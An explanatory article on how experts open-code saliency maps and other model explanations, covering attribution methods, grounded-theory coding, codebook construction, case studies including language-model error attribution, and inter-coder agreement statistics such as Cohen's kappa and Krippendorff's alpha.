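# Open coding of saliency maps and other model explanations: how experts do it and what it can show

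## Saliency maps and open coding: the background

Open coding of model explanations is a way to find out what a machine-learning model seems to rely on. Subject experts look at many explanations, each for a single decision by the model, and write a short label describing what they see in each. They then compare and count the labels. The explanations are often saliency maps, pictures in which colour marks the parts of an input that contributed most to the model's output. The labelling method comes from sociology.

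Suppose a radiologist is checking a program that scores chest scans for signs of a tumour. For each high-scoring scan, a second program lays a heatmap over the image. On the first scan, the red patch covers the corner where the scanner has printed its identification letters, and the lesion has hardly any colour. The radiologist writes "highlights the scanner label, not the lesion". After a hundred scans, the radiologist has used perhaps a dozen different descriptions, and that one appears 31 times.

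Whether we can conclude that the model reads the scanner label in about a third of cases depends on what a heatmap shows and what the labels people assign to heatmaps can establish.

### How attribution scores arise

The heatmap comes from an attribution method, a procedure that scores each part of an input for its contribution to the model's output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the model as a function $f$ that takes an input with $d$ parts (pixels, say, or words) and returns one number. The attribution method returns $d$ scores, one per part. For a classifier, the number $f$ returns is the score of one chosen class, so the maps for "tumour" and "healthy" can look different on the same scan. A saliency map displays the attribution scores, which can be done in different ways. For instance, scores can be negative, but a common kind of map shows only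 their size, so a region that lowered the tumour score looks as bright as one that raised it by the same amount.

Attribution is easiest for linear models. For example, $f = 2a - b$ outputs 5 at $a = 3$, $b = 1$. The contribution of $a$ is $2 \times 3 = 6$ and the contribution of $b$ is $-1$, which add up to the output. Most attribution methods belong to one of three families (gradients, removal of input parts, and backward propagation of relevance), and each family can produce these two values.

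Gradient methods start from the derivative, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Here the derivatives are 2 and $-1$. These measure sensitivity, and multiplying each by its input value gives the contributions, 6 and $-1$. The early saliency maps for image classifiers, which *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces to work by Simonyan and colleagues in 2013, showed the plain gradient. A known weakness of this method in deep networks is that the output often flattens out once the evidence for a class is strong, so the gradient can be close to zero at the pixels that provided the evidence.

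Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), is a response to this. The method picks a baseline input $x'$, such as an all-black image, moves in a straight line from there to the real input $x$, and accumulates the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

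The scores then sum exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. However, they also depend on the baseline. If a pixel is black in both the scan and the baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, so the pixel scores zero however the network uses it. This is a problem for chest X-rays, where air is dark and a collapsed lung can show up as a dark area.

Removal methods take away parts of the input and measure how the output changes. In the linear example, setting $a$ to zero takes the output from 5 down to $-1$, a drop of 6. Setting $b$ to zero raises it to 6, so $b$ had been contributing $-1$. On an image, the simplest version (occlusion) slides a grey patch across the picture and records how far the score falls at each position. LIME blanks out many random combinations of regions and fits a small linear model to the results. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) groups 26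 existing methods under this principle. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that removal methods are convenient because they need access only to the model's inputs and outputs, whereas gradient methods need its internals. But an image classifier cannot take an input with missing pixels, so the removed region has to be filled with something, such as grey, a blur or a piece of another scan, and the choice can change the score.

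Backward propagation of relevance begins at the output. The best-known version, layer-wise relevance propagation, treats the output value as a quantity to hand back through the network. Each unit passes its share to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them added to its sum. If unit $i$ has activation $x_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ij}$ to unit $j$, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{k} x_{k} w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

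In the linear example, a single output unit has a relevance of 5. Input $a$ contributed 6 to that total and $b$ contributed $-1$, so $a$ receives $\tfrac{6}{5} \times 5 = 6$ and $b$ receives $-1$. The total stays the same from layer to layer. In a real network the denominator can come close to zero, so practitioners add a small constant to it or give positive contributions extra weight, and the map depends partly on which variant they choose.

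Much the same methods work for text, but they produce coloured words instead of a heatmap. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes that researchers have also used attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that set how much one word draws on another. Sun also notes that scoring words one at a time can miss how they relate. In a fact-checking task, for example, it may matter that the same name appears in both the claim and the evidence, but separate scores for the two words cannot show this. Some newer methods therefore score pairs of words or phrases.

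This agreement on the linear example disappears once inputs interact. Sarpong and Commey use the smallest possible case, $f = x_1 x_2$ at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, where the output is 1. Removing either input takes the output to zero, so removing them one at a time credits each with 1, and the credits sum to 2, twice the output. Gradient times input gives the same credits. The output is nonzero only because both inputs are present, and nothing in the function determines how to divide it between them.

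One can adopt a rule for dividing the credit. Shapley values, which come from game theory and underlie the popular SHAP method, average over the orders in which one could add the inputs. Whichever input comes last gets all the credit, so on average each gets half. Integrated gradients also gives half to each if the baseline is $(0, 0)$, but with a baseline of $(1, 0)$ it gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. Both answers add up correctly, and they differ because they compare the input with different baselines.

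In the radiologist's case, suppose (unrealistically) that $x_1$ stands for a shadow on the lung and $x_2$ for the scanner label, and that the model gives a high score only when both are present. The colour is divided equally between shadow and label if the baseline is an empty image, but all of it goes to the label if the baseline already contains the shadow. The radiologist would write different things about the two maps, although the model and the scan are the same.

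Real networks contain many interactions like this, and the disagreement is large in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. In that comparison, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means the same ordering of the inputs, 0 no relation). Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that researchers should report the baseline and similar choices along with the heatmap. Reporting these choices is a minimum requirement for anyone who codes saliency maps, because changing the baseline can change the codes.

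### Open coding and its relatives

The labelling half of the procedure goes back to two sociologists, Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss, who in the 1960s studied how hospital staff deal with dying patients. They wanted a systematic way to build theories from interviews and field notes, rather than test theories the researcher already had. They called the approach grounded theory and set it out in a 1967 book, *The Discovery of Grounded Theory*.

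One chapter of that book had already appeared as an article. In *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis*, Glaser (1965) tells the analyst to code each incident under as many categories as fit, and to compare it with earlier incidents in the same category before moving on. For example, nurses said of a dying patient that he was so young, or wondered how the husband and children would manage. Glaser coded these remarks as "social loss". Comparing them showed that nurses saw some patients as a greater loss than others, and that care tended to vary with the perceived loss. After three or four incidents in a category, the analyst usually has many half-formed ideas, and Glaser's second rule is to stop coding at that point and write a memo.

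The name "open coding" comes from a later version of the method, which Strauss described in 1987 and then developed with Juliet Corbin. Corbin and Strauss (1990), in *Grounded Theory Research*, define it as the interpretive process of breaking data down analytically. The analyst divides the material into pieces, gives each piece a conceptual label, compares the pieces, and groups those that belong together. In one of their examples, a patient spreads the morning's activities out and rests between shaving and bathing. The analyst labels this "pacing" and gives the same label to other incidents that prove similar when compared. "Pacing" later joins "self-medicating" and "watching one's diet" in a broader category of things people do for themselves to control an illness.

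Every step of open coding has a counterpart with heatmaps. The radiologist must decide whether to label the whole map or each bright region in it. One code might be "highlights the scanner label". If the red patch on scan 40 is on a handwritten sticker, the radiologist must go back and decide whether that code fits or the sticker needs its own. Eventually the radiologist may group the label, the sticker and a metal clip on the gown under "objects outside the body".

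Corbin and Strauss require more of a category than a heading over similar codes. The analyst must also work out its properties, the conditions that give rise to it and what follows from it. Relating categories to their subcategories in this way is called axial coding, and it uses a fixed scheme of conditions, context, strategies and consequences. (Selective coding comes later and ties all the categories to one central idea.) Part of axial coding would be useful with saliency maps, for example to check whether the scanner-label code appears mostly on scans from one hospital. But the strategies in the scheme are those of people dealing with a situation, and it is hard to see what the equivalent would be in a heatmap.

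Glaser rejected much of this apparatus. *Grounded Theory as a General Research Methodology* recounts how *Basics of Qualitative Research*, which Strauss and Corbin published in 1990, led to a lasting split between him and Strauss. Glaser's side also objected to researchers who borrow single techniques and still call their work grounded theory, which *Remodeling Grounded Theory* dismisses as cherry picking. By that standard, coding heatmaps is not grounded theory, because it borrows only one technique. Borrowing it is reasonable, but the technique alone does not provide the aims or safeguards of the whole method.

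The founders of open coding did not intend it to produce percentages. Glaser says that constant comparison does not guarantee that two analysts will get the same results from the same data, and that it suggests hypotheses without testing them, even provisionally. Corbin and Strauss allow that incidents can be counted afterwards, but warn that someone who is counting may miss an event that nobody has labelled yet. The radiologist with "31 out of 100" has gone beyond open coding as its founders meant it, and so has anyone who reports Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two coders that corrects for chance.

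Thematic analysis also starts from codes and builds towards themes, which are broader patterns of meaning across a body of material. The term covers practices that have little in common, several of which are distinguished in *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis* by Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, the psychologists whose version is the most widely used. At one end, "coding reliability" approaches use structured coding and procedures for showing that it is accurate and reliable. At the other end, Braun and Clarke's own "reflexive" approach treats the researcher's subjectivity as inescapable and welcome, and does not aim for agreement between coders. If a researcher reports only a "thematic analysis" of saliency maps, readers therefore learn little about how the labels were produced.

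Content analysis is closer to what the radiologist ends up doing. *Systematic content analysis* describes a quantitative form in which researchers mostly fix the categories in advance and analyse the results statistically. Categories can also come from the text itself, which Hsieh and Shannon, in *Three approaches to qualitative content analysis* (2005), call conventional content analysis. They call the analysis directed when the initial codes come from a theory or earlier findings, and summative when it starts from counts of words or content. *Chart, Don’t Theme*, a guide for people who review research literature, allows any mixture of categories drawn from the text and from theory or earlier findings, and limits the goal to describing which concepts are present and how often.

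Coding the hundred scans involves two jobs that the social sciences have tended to keep apart. Open coding produces the list of labels, and content analysis with a fixed list produces the count. The count can be wrong when the same coder does both in one pass. The sticker code did not exist until scan 40, so its total will be too low unless the radiologist goes back over the first 39 scans.

### From people's words to a program's output

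Corbin and Strauss accept video tapes, letters and newspapers as data for grounded theory, alongside interviews, so pictures can be used too. But they assume that the material records people doing things. In open coding, as they define it, the analyst compares events, actions and interactions, and the underlying theory is that people see their circumstances, often accurately, and choose how to respond. When a patient talks about resting between shaving and bathing, the analyst can ask why. The label "pacing" is a guess at what the patient is trying to do, and the patient could confirm or correct it.

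A saliency map is the output of one algorithm applied to another. No one intended its red patches to mean anything, so a coder cannot ask what they meant. A pattern that recurs across a hundred maps may come from the classifier, the attribution method (for instance, if black pixels always score zero), or the colour scale of the display. Interviewers face a loosely similar problem because people misremember and put things politely, but they don't have to check whether the tape recorder introduced a theme.

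Researchers distinguish between the plausibility and the faithfulness of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to humans (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*). The radiologist would find a heatmap plausible if it centred on the lesion, but not if it centred on the scanner label. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what determined the model's output. The heatmap centred on the scanner label is faithful if the label raised the tumour score, even though the radiologist finds it implausible.

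## What coders label and how they build the codes

Researchers code three kinds of statement, all of which could appear in remarks about the radiologist's heatmaps. "The red patch covers the scanner label" describes a heatmap. "I would not rely on this picture" is a reader's reaction to one. "The program goes by which hospital took the scan" is a guess about the model. The resulting labels can look so alike that it is easy to treat them as the same kind of evidence.

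### Maps, comments and accounts

Labels that describe the map itself support claims about a set of maps. For example, coders might report that an attribution method, used with a particular baseline and colour scale, put most of the colour on the scanner label in 31 of 100 scans. Anyone with the same maps and codebook can repeat the coding to check this count.

Researchers can learn about a map's readers from their comments on it. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) trained three networks to recognise nine types of blood cell. They explained the networks' decisions with Grad-CAM, a gradient method that scores coarse regions of an image and keeps only those that count in favour of the chosen class. Three pathologists who specialise in blood diseases each rated 50 heatmaps without knowing the correct answers, and could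 add comments. The researchers coded all 450 comments using what they call a grounded theory approach. The most common code was "accurate localization" (31.6%), followed by "useful for confirmation" (28.4%), "increased confidence" (25.6%), "too diffuse" (8.4%) and "background noise" (5.3%).

Only "too diffuse" and "background noise", together about 14% of the comments, describe how a map looks. More than half of the comments record an effect on the reader. "Accurate localization" sounds like a description of the map, but one of the positive comments reads "The attention on eosinophilic granules is exactly what I look for". That pathologist was comparing the heatmap with their own way of working, which is a judgement of plausibility. Mehmood and colleagues say themselves that agreement from experts cannot show that Grad-CAM is faithful to the network. (Also, 31.6% of comments is not 31.6%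 of maps, since there were on average three comments per map.)

None of the comments suggested that a heatmap had misled the pathologist towards a wrong diagnosis, but a misled pathologist might not notice. The sample contained 15 wrong predictions, and in six of them the pathologist's trust stayed the same or rose after seeing the heatmap. The true count may be higher than six, because the paper reports that trust fell in nine of those 15 cases but in only two of all 150. Both figures cannot be right if they measure the same thing.

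Other experts have been much less pleased. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, showed seven radiologists five saliency maps from a model that looks for an inherited muscle disease in MRI scans. The researchers grouped the radiologists' responses into five themes, including spatial accuracy, clinical usefulness and trustworthiness, but gave no percentages. One radiologist wrote, "Not reliable: I disagree with what the AI is highlighting". That disagreement may be a sound reason not to use the map in a clinic, but it is an objection to the map's plausibility. The map may still be faithful to the model.

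Accounts of what the model does are a step further from the map. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether saliency maps help people understand a network that recognises objects in photographs. Their 64 participants had a technical background but were not necessarily machine learning experts. For each of 14 new photographs, participants looked at 12 examples of the network's earlier decisions and then predicted whether it would detect the cat or horse. Half also saw a saliency map beside each example. All participants listed two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to.

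Two authors coded these answers and sorted the codes into two groups. "Saliency-Features" were things close to the animal that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs, fur or a saddle. "General-Attributes" were broader properties of the picture, such as colour, background or blur. Saliency-Features made up 83.9% of the features named by participants who saw the maps and 54.6% of those named by participants who did not. The codes are good evidence that maps change what people believe about a network, but seeing the maps raised the share of correct predictions about what the network would do only from 55.1% to 60.7%.

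One reason, according to Alqaraawi and colleagues, may be that saliency maps don't usually show when a network responds to contrast or lighting, because these properties don't belong to particular pixels. People who code the maps directly are also likely to miss these properties. Their codebook is unlikely to contain the code "low contrast", even if contrast strongly affects the model's output.

Their grouping also has a weakness, because it counts trees in the background as a General-Attribute even though a heatmap can highlight a tree as easily as a leg. Someone who learned from the maps that the network reacts to trees would therefore have lowered the figure meant to show the maps' influence.

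### Choosing cases and fixing the display

Coding starts with a choice of cases, which limits the patterns coders can find. Mehmood and colleagues chose their 150 images to include every cell type and both right and wrong predictions. As a result, 10% of their sample were errors, although the model is right about 99% of the time. Including more errors is sensible for finding out what goes wrong, but percentages from such a sample do not carry over to everyday use. The type of case also affects how much there is to code. Alqaraawi and colleagues found that when the network missed an animal, the map usually highlighted very little, so they showed participants six correct detections for every three misses and three false alarms.

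The next step is to decide how to display the maps, since the coder sees colours and not scores. One decision is how to scale the scores (normalisation). Suppose the highest score is 4.0 on one map and 0.4 on another. If the software divides each score by the highest on the same map, both maps get a bright red peak, and the coder cannot see that one peak is ten times as strong. Dividing all the scores by the same number preserves the difference but leaves the second map almost blank.

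Another choice is the threshold below which the software shows no colour. If the lesion scores 1.0 and the scanner label 0.45, a threshold of 0.5 colours only the lesion. A threshold of 0.4 colours both, and the radiologist writes a different code.

Coders will also disagree about codes if they interpret the colours differently, even when they see the same shapes. Grad-CAM discards evidence against the chosen class, so an uncoloured region may have played no part or may have lowered the score. Even a legend may not prevent confusion. In the muscle study, the researchers compared the maps with outlines of diseased tissue, but one radiologist praised a map for identifying the healthier part of the muscle, and another complained that a map covered only some of the healthy tissue. Both radiologists seem to have read the colour as a mark of health.

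Some codes may describe how the explanation was drawn more than how the model works. In the blood-cell study, each heatmap averaged the maps from three networks, which overlapped only in part. A pathologist who found a map "too diffuse" may have been looking at three compact patches in slightly different places. In the cat and horse study, the researchers chose layer-wise relevance propagation partly because it traces the contours of objects, which people in their pilot studies preferred. Participants who saw these maps mentioned the animal's outline far more often than the others did. The network may well use outlines, but a method that traces contours would encourage that answer even if it didn't.

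Researchers should settle the heatmap's scaling, threshold and colour scale before anyone writes a code, and record them in the codebook. Coders also need the original image next to the heatmap, because the colour can hide the part of the image it marks.

### From first labels to a codebook

The coder must also choose the unit of coding. If the unit is the whole map, a scan with one red patch on the lesion and another on the scanner label needs either two codes or a rule for picking one. If the unit is the region, the same scan supplies two units, and scans with many small patches count for more in the total. In the blood-cell study, the unit was the comment. In the cat and horse study, it was a participant's answer, which could receive several codes. Some participants wrote far more than others, so the researchers calculated each person's share of Saliency-Features before averaging, which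 kept those who wrote the most from dominating the result.

Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) give a particularly clear account of the next steps in *DEEPHYPERION*, a software testing paper. They built a tool that searches for inputs on which a neural network fails. For this they needed a list of the ways in which inputs can differ, which they produced by open coding. Their coders labelled pictures of handwritten digits and drawings of virtual roads, but the same procedure applies directly to saliency maps.

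The coding began with a pilot of 30 digits. Three of the authors labelled 20 digits each, so every digit had two coders. Coders could reuse an existing label or make a new one, and they gave each label a value on a five-step scale. For "boldness", for example, the scale ran from very thin (−2) to very thick (2). A web application assigned the digits and tracked conflicts.

The pilot ended with a consensus meeting. The coders ignored differences of a single step, such as "low" against "very low". They discussed larger differences, and if the two people who had labelled the digit could not agree, the others decided. The coders could also add codes that everyone had missed, and they added "rotation", the tilt of a digit, this way.

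After the meeting they switched to single coders. Each of the three labelled 200 new digits alone, 600 in all. They did the same with the roads, using 40 in the pilot and then 400 with one coder per road. Zohdinasab and colleagues argue that one coder per item is usually enough once everyone understands the codes in the same way, and that the time saved is better spent on more items. The drawback is that nobody will notice if a coder later starts using a label differently. They added rotation to the list after the double coding had finished, so they had no agreement figure for that code, though a second short pilot would have given them one.

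For each code, they also looked for a quantity that a computer can measure and compared it with the coders' values. The coders' "discontinuity" values had a correlation of 0.90 with the measured gaps between strokes. For "smoothness", the best measure they found had a correlation of 0.05, and the coders had agreed on only 66% of digits even when differences of one step counted as agreement, so "smoothness" was dropped. People who code saliency maps could run the same check. For a code such as "highlights the scanner label", they could measure the share of the total score that falls inside a box drawn around the label.

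A pilot usually produces too many codes, so coders have to merge some. In the cat and horse study, the two authors made their codes separately and then agreed on a simpler shared list. "Leash" and "saddle" became "equipment", while "contrast", "blur", "lighting" and "occlusion" became "image quality". Merging makes counting easier but loses detail. Blur and occlusion are different problems for a network, but once they share a code, coders have to go back to the answers to separate them.

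Merged codes need written definitions and rules for borderline cases. In one study, for example, the word "texture" needed a rule. If a participant meant the pattern on the animal, the answer was coded as "fur", which counted as a Saliency-Feature. If the participant meant the texture of the picture in general, it counted as a General-Attribute. Without such a rule, two coders could put the same answers in opposite groups. Once the rules are written, the coders can recode the pilot cases and code the rest.

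### A full example: why a language model chose the wrong word

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, coded heatmaps of mistakes made by language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and in this study it always wrote the token with the highest score. The researchers looked for the first wrong token in a failed answer and asked why the model had preferred it to a better one. They therefore applied the attribution method to the difference between two logits:

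$$\Delta\ell = \ell(\text{wrong token}) - \ell(\text{better token})$$

The heatmaps came from AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for language models. Red tokens pushed the model towards the wrong choice, and blue tokens pushed it towards the better one.

The failures came from small open models of the Qwen3 family on four standard benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Failures collected | Share kept for coding |
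|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | long tasks with software tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | programming | 270 | 19.6% |

Most failures never reached the coders. Four large language models each proposed the first wrong token, and people checked the cases where at least two models agreed. The researchers then looked for a better token that would lead the model to a correct answer when it replaced the wrong one. They also required a logit difference of more than 1, which means that the model considered the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely as the better one. Finding a better token was the hardest step, and it ruled out about two thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2.

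The remaining failures each depend on a single identifiable token, and the model could have recovered from them. Mistakes that build up over many steps are mostly missing, so we can learn little about them from the codes. The number of coded cases is also unclear. The shares in the table imply about 145 cases for IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus together, but an appendix describes 57 as all the clean cases from those three.

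The authors first decided whether the heatmap made the failure understandable. If it did not, they turned to an attribution graph, which shows how the scores pass from layer to layer inside the model. If the graph did not help either, they recorded that there was no clue. They then gave each case they could explain one of three codes: the model had underweighted relevant tokens, overweighted irrelevant tokens, or done both.

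Their example of underweighting is a request for a travel plan in the style of Shakespeare, without any commas. The smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. On its heatmap, the word "commas" in the instruction had no blue, but on a larger model's heatmap it was clearly blue. Their example of overweighting is a programming task in which a function receives two numbers, `a` and `b`, in either order, so the loop has to start from the smaller one. The model started the loop from `a`, and the heatmap was strongly red on the `(a` in the function's first line.

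The word "irrelevant" in this code reflects the coder's view of the task, since nothing in the heatmap marks `(a` as irrelevant. The function names its inputs there, and a correct program has to use that name too. Another programmer might call the token relevant and say that the model used it wrongly. "Underweighted" also depends on the coder, who has to decide which words should have been blue. In both cases, the coder compares a heatmap with a person's idea of how to solve the task. This is reasonable for finding bugs, but the codebook should state whose idea it is and, if possible, have coders mark the relevant words before they see any colours.

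The comma example shows how much a label can depend on a code's definition. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues praise AttnLRP for giving high importance to "not allowed" and "commas" in the same request, while a plain gradient map highlights "Japan" and "Shakespearean". Yet they coded this failure as too little weight on the instruction. Both descriptions can be true if "commas" had a large score in the wrong direction, so that mentioning commas made the model more likely to write one. "Underweighted" would then be a misleading name, and the codebook would need another code for relevant words that make the error more likely. A coder who had only the gradient map would probably have coded the same mistake as "overweighted irrelevant tokens".

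### The need for a "no clue" code

In the appendix that counts 57 cases, the heatmap alone gave no clue in 23 (40%). If the coders had been forced to choose between underweighting and overweighting, they would have divided those 23 cases between the two, and the results would have made the heatmaps look much more informative than they were.

Tan and colleagues divide the scores on each heatmap by the largest one, so at least one token always appears in full colour, even if all the scores are tiny. This puts pressure on coders to find something in every heatmap.

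They also leave special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of the text, out of this scaling and show them in grey. Language models tend to give the first token a great deal of attention regardless of the text, and including its score would make everything else look pale. But the grey tokens are sometimes needed to explain the output. In one of the mathematics failures, the attribution graph traced the wrong choice mainly to that first token and hardly at all to the reasoning in the prompt. A coder with only the heatmap would have had no evidence to explain the failure.

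In other cases, a heatmap cannot show the cause. After writing that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, one model continued the calculation with the digit 0 where 1 was correct. A heatmap can show which numbers in the prompt the model used, but not how it went wrong in multiplying them. The authors left many mathematics failures unexplained for this reason.

Even the code "no clue" needs a rule for when it applies. In one IFEval case, the prompt told the model to first repeat the request and then give names in double angle brackets. The model had already repeated the request and should have opened a bracket, but it wrote "First". The heatmap was strongly red on "First" in the prompt and strongly blue on the words about brackets. The paper codes this case as no clue from the heatmap, because the heatmap did not explain why the red tokens outweighed the blue ones. Another coder could easily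 have chosen "overweighted irrelevant tokens", since the instruction to repeat the request no longer applied. The rule has to specify whether a heatmap must show only which tokens pushed the model toward the error, or also why they outweighed the others.

### How far the authors checked their codes

Two of the authors labelled the cases separately and measured how often they gave the same code. They did this once before discussing their definitions and again afterwards:

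| What they coded | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the heatmap or graph explained the failure | IFEval 71.4% (21 cases), MATH 50.0% (16), EvalPlus 47.4% (19) | EvalPlus 88.2% (34 cases) |
| Which type of failure it was | IFEval 38.9% (18 cases), MATH 40.0% (5), EvalPlus 58.3% (12) | EvalPlus 83.3% (24 cases) |

These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. The improvement on EvalPlus is large and may well be real. The 19 cases from before the discussion and the 34 from after it add up to 53, which is 19.6% of 270, so the authors probably used fresh cases the second time. That is a better test than relabelling cases they had just discussed. But they repeated the measurement only for EvalPlus, so the only figure for agreement on the type of failure in IFEval, the source of the comma example, is 38.9%.

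The main finding is that underweighting relevant tokens is the most common type of failure on all four benchmarks. On IFEval, it made up 70% of the 20 cases that received a type, and another 25% were coded as both types. The finding was fairly stable when the authors let the model write out its reasoning before it answered. Of 21 cases, 16 kept the same code, and the share of underweighting fell to 58%. This comparison does not show whether a different pair of coders would have arrived at the same shares.

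The paper also tests the maps by masking. For 60 randomly chosen failures, it masks tokens one at a time, from the highest score down, until the model no longer prefers the wrong token. With AttnLRP, this took 1.7 tokens on average and worked every time. It took 2.0 with CP-LRP, a related method, and 3.7 with plain gradients, which worked in 96.7% of cases. Tokens that AttnLRP ranks highly therefore seem to affect the model's choice, although the comparison would be stronger if it included random masking.

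The masking check provides much less evidence about the codes. It hides the tokens with the most weight, whereas the most common code is about tokens with too little. To test "underweighted relevant tokens", one would have to strengthen the neglected instruction, perhaps by repeating it, and see whether the model then follows it. One could test "overweighted irrelevant tokens" by masking the token the coder had named, but the authors masked whatever ranked highest, whether or not a coder had called it irrelevant. They also counted it as a success if the model moved from the wrong token to another wrong one.

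### Inspection without a codebook

Many researchers look at explanations without coding them. For example, one group of software engineers studied seven neural networks that detect security flaws in program code. For each function, they added up the attribution scores within each line and kept the ten lines with the highest totals. They then read a sample of cases, including correct detections, false alarms and misses, and noted recurring patterns. The high-scoring lines were often loops, conditions, the first line of the function, memory operations and lines that print error messages.

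This is close to the early stage of open coding, when a coder is still collecting impressions. Nobody had to decide whether a given function showed the pattern, so there is no count of functions that did, and there are no judgments for a second person to agree or disagree with. Keeping exactly ten lines also gives every function ten "important" lines, even when the scores show no clear pattern, so a result of "no clue" cannot occur.

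The engineers then searched for the keywords automatically and compared how often each appeared in the highlighted lines and in the functions as a whole, a step that many coding studies leave out. The word "error" was 2.79 times as frequent in the highlighted lines as in the functions overall, while "if" was only 1.10 times as frequent. Someone reading the highlights would notice many conditions, but mostly because conditions are common in code generally. A hand count of codes needs the same comparison. If the scanner label takes up a third of every scan, a heatmap would fall on it about a third of the time by chance.

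Reading individual cases still revealed something that keyword counts would have missed. In one function, a network correctly detected that the program never releases a piece of memory. The ten highest-scoring lines included the start of the function and several lines about errors, but not the line that reserves the memory. The engineers could have defined a code for this, such as "correct answer, cause not highlighted", and reported how often it happened.

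### A specimen codebook

The radiologist could use the following invented codebook for the hundred chest scans. Each whole map gets one code. "Coloured area" means all pixels with at least half the map's highest score. The radiologist outlines the lesion on the plain scan before opening the heatmap.

| Code | Definition | Use it when | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | The colour is mainly on the suspected tumour. | More than half of the coloured area is inside the outline. | The colour is on an old scar next to the tumour. The scar is outside the outline, so this is not "lesion". |
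| Label or object | The colour is mainly on something that is not part of the patient's body. | More than half of the coloured area is on printed letters, stickers, clips or devices. | A pacemaker is inside the body but is not tissue. Use this code. |
| Spread out | The colour covers much of the scan without a main target. | The coloured area fills more than a third of the scan, and neither of the codes above applies. | There are two small, separate patches. This is not "spread out", so check whether either patch holds more than half of the colour. |
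| No clue | The coder cannot connect the colour with anything that would explain the score. | None of the other codes applies after a second look at the plain scan. | The colour is on a normal rib. Use this code and write a note. If ribs keep appearing, make a new code and go back over the earlier maps. |

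## Agreement between coders

Someone else should be able to apply a codebook and arrive at the same codes. To check this, the radiologist gives the codebook and the hundred scans to a colleague. The two of them code the maps separately and count how often their codes match. This count is easy to misread, because two coders can match on most maps even when their codes have little to do with what the maps show.

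### Cohen's kappa

Take a single yes/no question: is the colour on this map mainly on the lesion? Suppose the two radiologists give the same answer on 80 of the 100 maps. Some of these matches are luck, since two people answering at random would also match sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for the matches we would expect from luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.80, and $P_e$ is the agreement we would expect by chance if each coder said yes as often as they did, but without looking at the maps. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

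$P_e$ depends on how common each answer is. Suppose the two coders label a balanced set of 100 maps. Both say yes to 40 and both say no to another 40. They disagree on the remaining 20, with each coder saying yes to ten of them. Each coder has then said yes to half the maps, so by chance both would say yes a quarter of the time and both would say no a quarter of the time. $P_e$ is therefore 0.50, and kappa is $(0.80 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.60$.

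In a lopsided set, the colour is usually on the lesion. Both coders say yes to 78 maps and no to 2. They disagree on 20, as before, with each coder saying yes to 10 of those. Raw agreement is still 80%, but each coder has now said yes to 88 maps, so $P_e$ is $0.88^2 + 0.12^2$, or about 0.789. Kappa is $(0.80 - 0.789)/(1 - 0.789)$, which is about 0.05.

The low figure is fair. With 88 yeses each, the coders would reach about 77 joint yeses and between one and two joint noes by chance alone, and they actually had 78 and 2. The radiologist most wants to find the "no" maps, because on those the model may be relying on something other than the lesion. Each coder marked 12 maps "no", but they agreed on only two of them.

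Statisticians call this combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec and colleagues, 2017) finds that it tends to appear once one answer makes up more than about 60% of cases. In the extreme case, where one coder says yes to everything, raw agreement and chance agreement both equal the share of cases in which the other coder says yes, so kappa is zero however high the raw agreement. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about harm from AI, where kappa fell to 0.000 on some sets because one of the two annotators gave every comment the same label.

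Kappa is also unstable when one answer is rare. In the lopsided set, kappa would have risen from 0.05 to 0.20 if the coders had agreed on "no" for two of the maps they split on, one that only the first coder had marked "yes" and one that only the second had. This is one reason to report a confidence interval with kappa, as *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends.

### Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1

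Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. It takes the amount by which the coders actually differ, $D_o$, divides it by the amount that luck alone would produce, $D_e$, and subtracts the result from 1:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

As James explains, alpha works with any number of coders, can handle missing codes, and can treat some disagreements as smaller than others. That makes it useful if three radiologists each code only part of the set, or if they rate how diffuse a map is on a five-step scale. But it does not remove the paradox. Alpha estimates chance agreement from the coders' pooled answers, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each coder's own rate of yeses, and with two coders and a yes/no code the two results are usually close.

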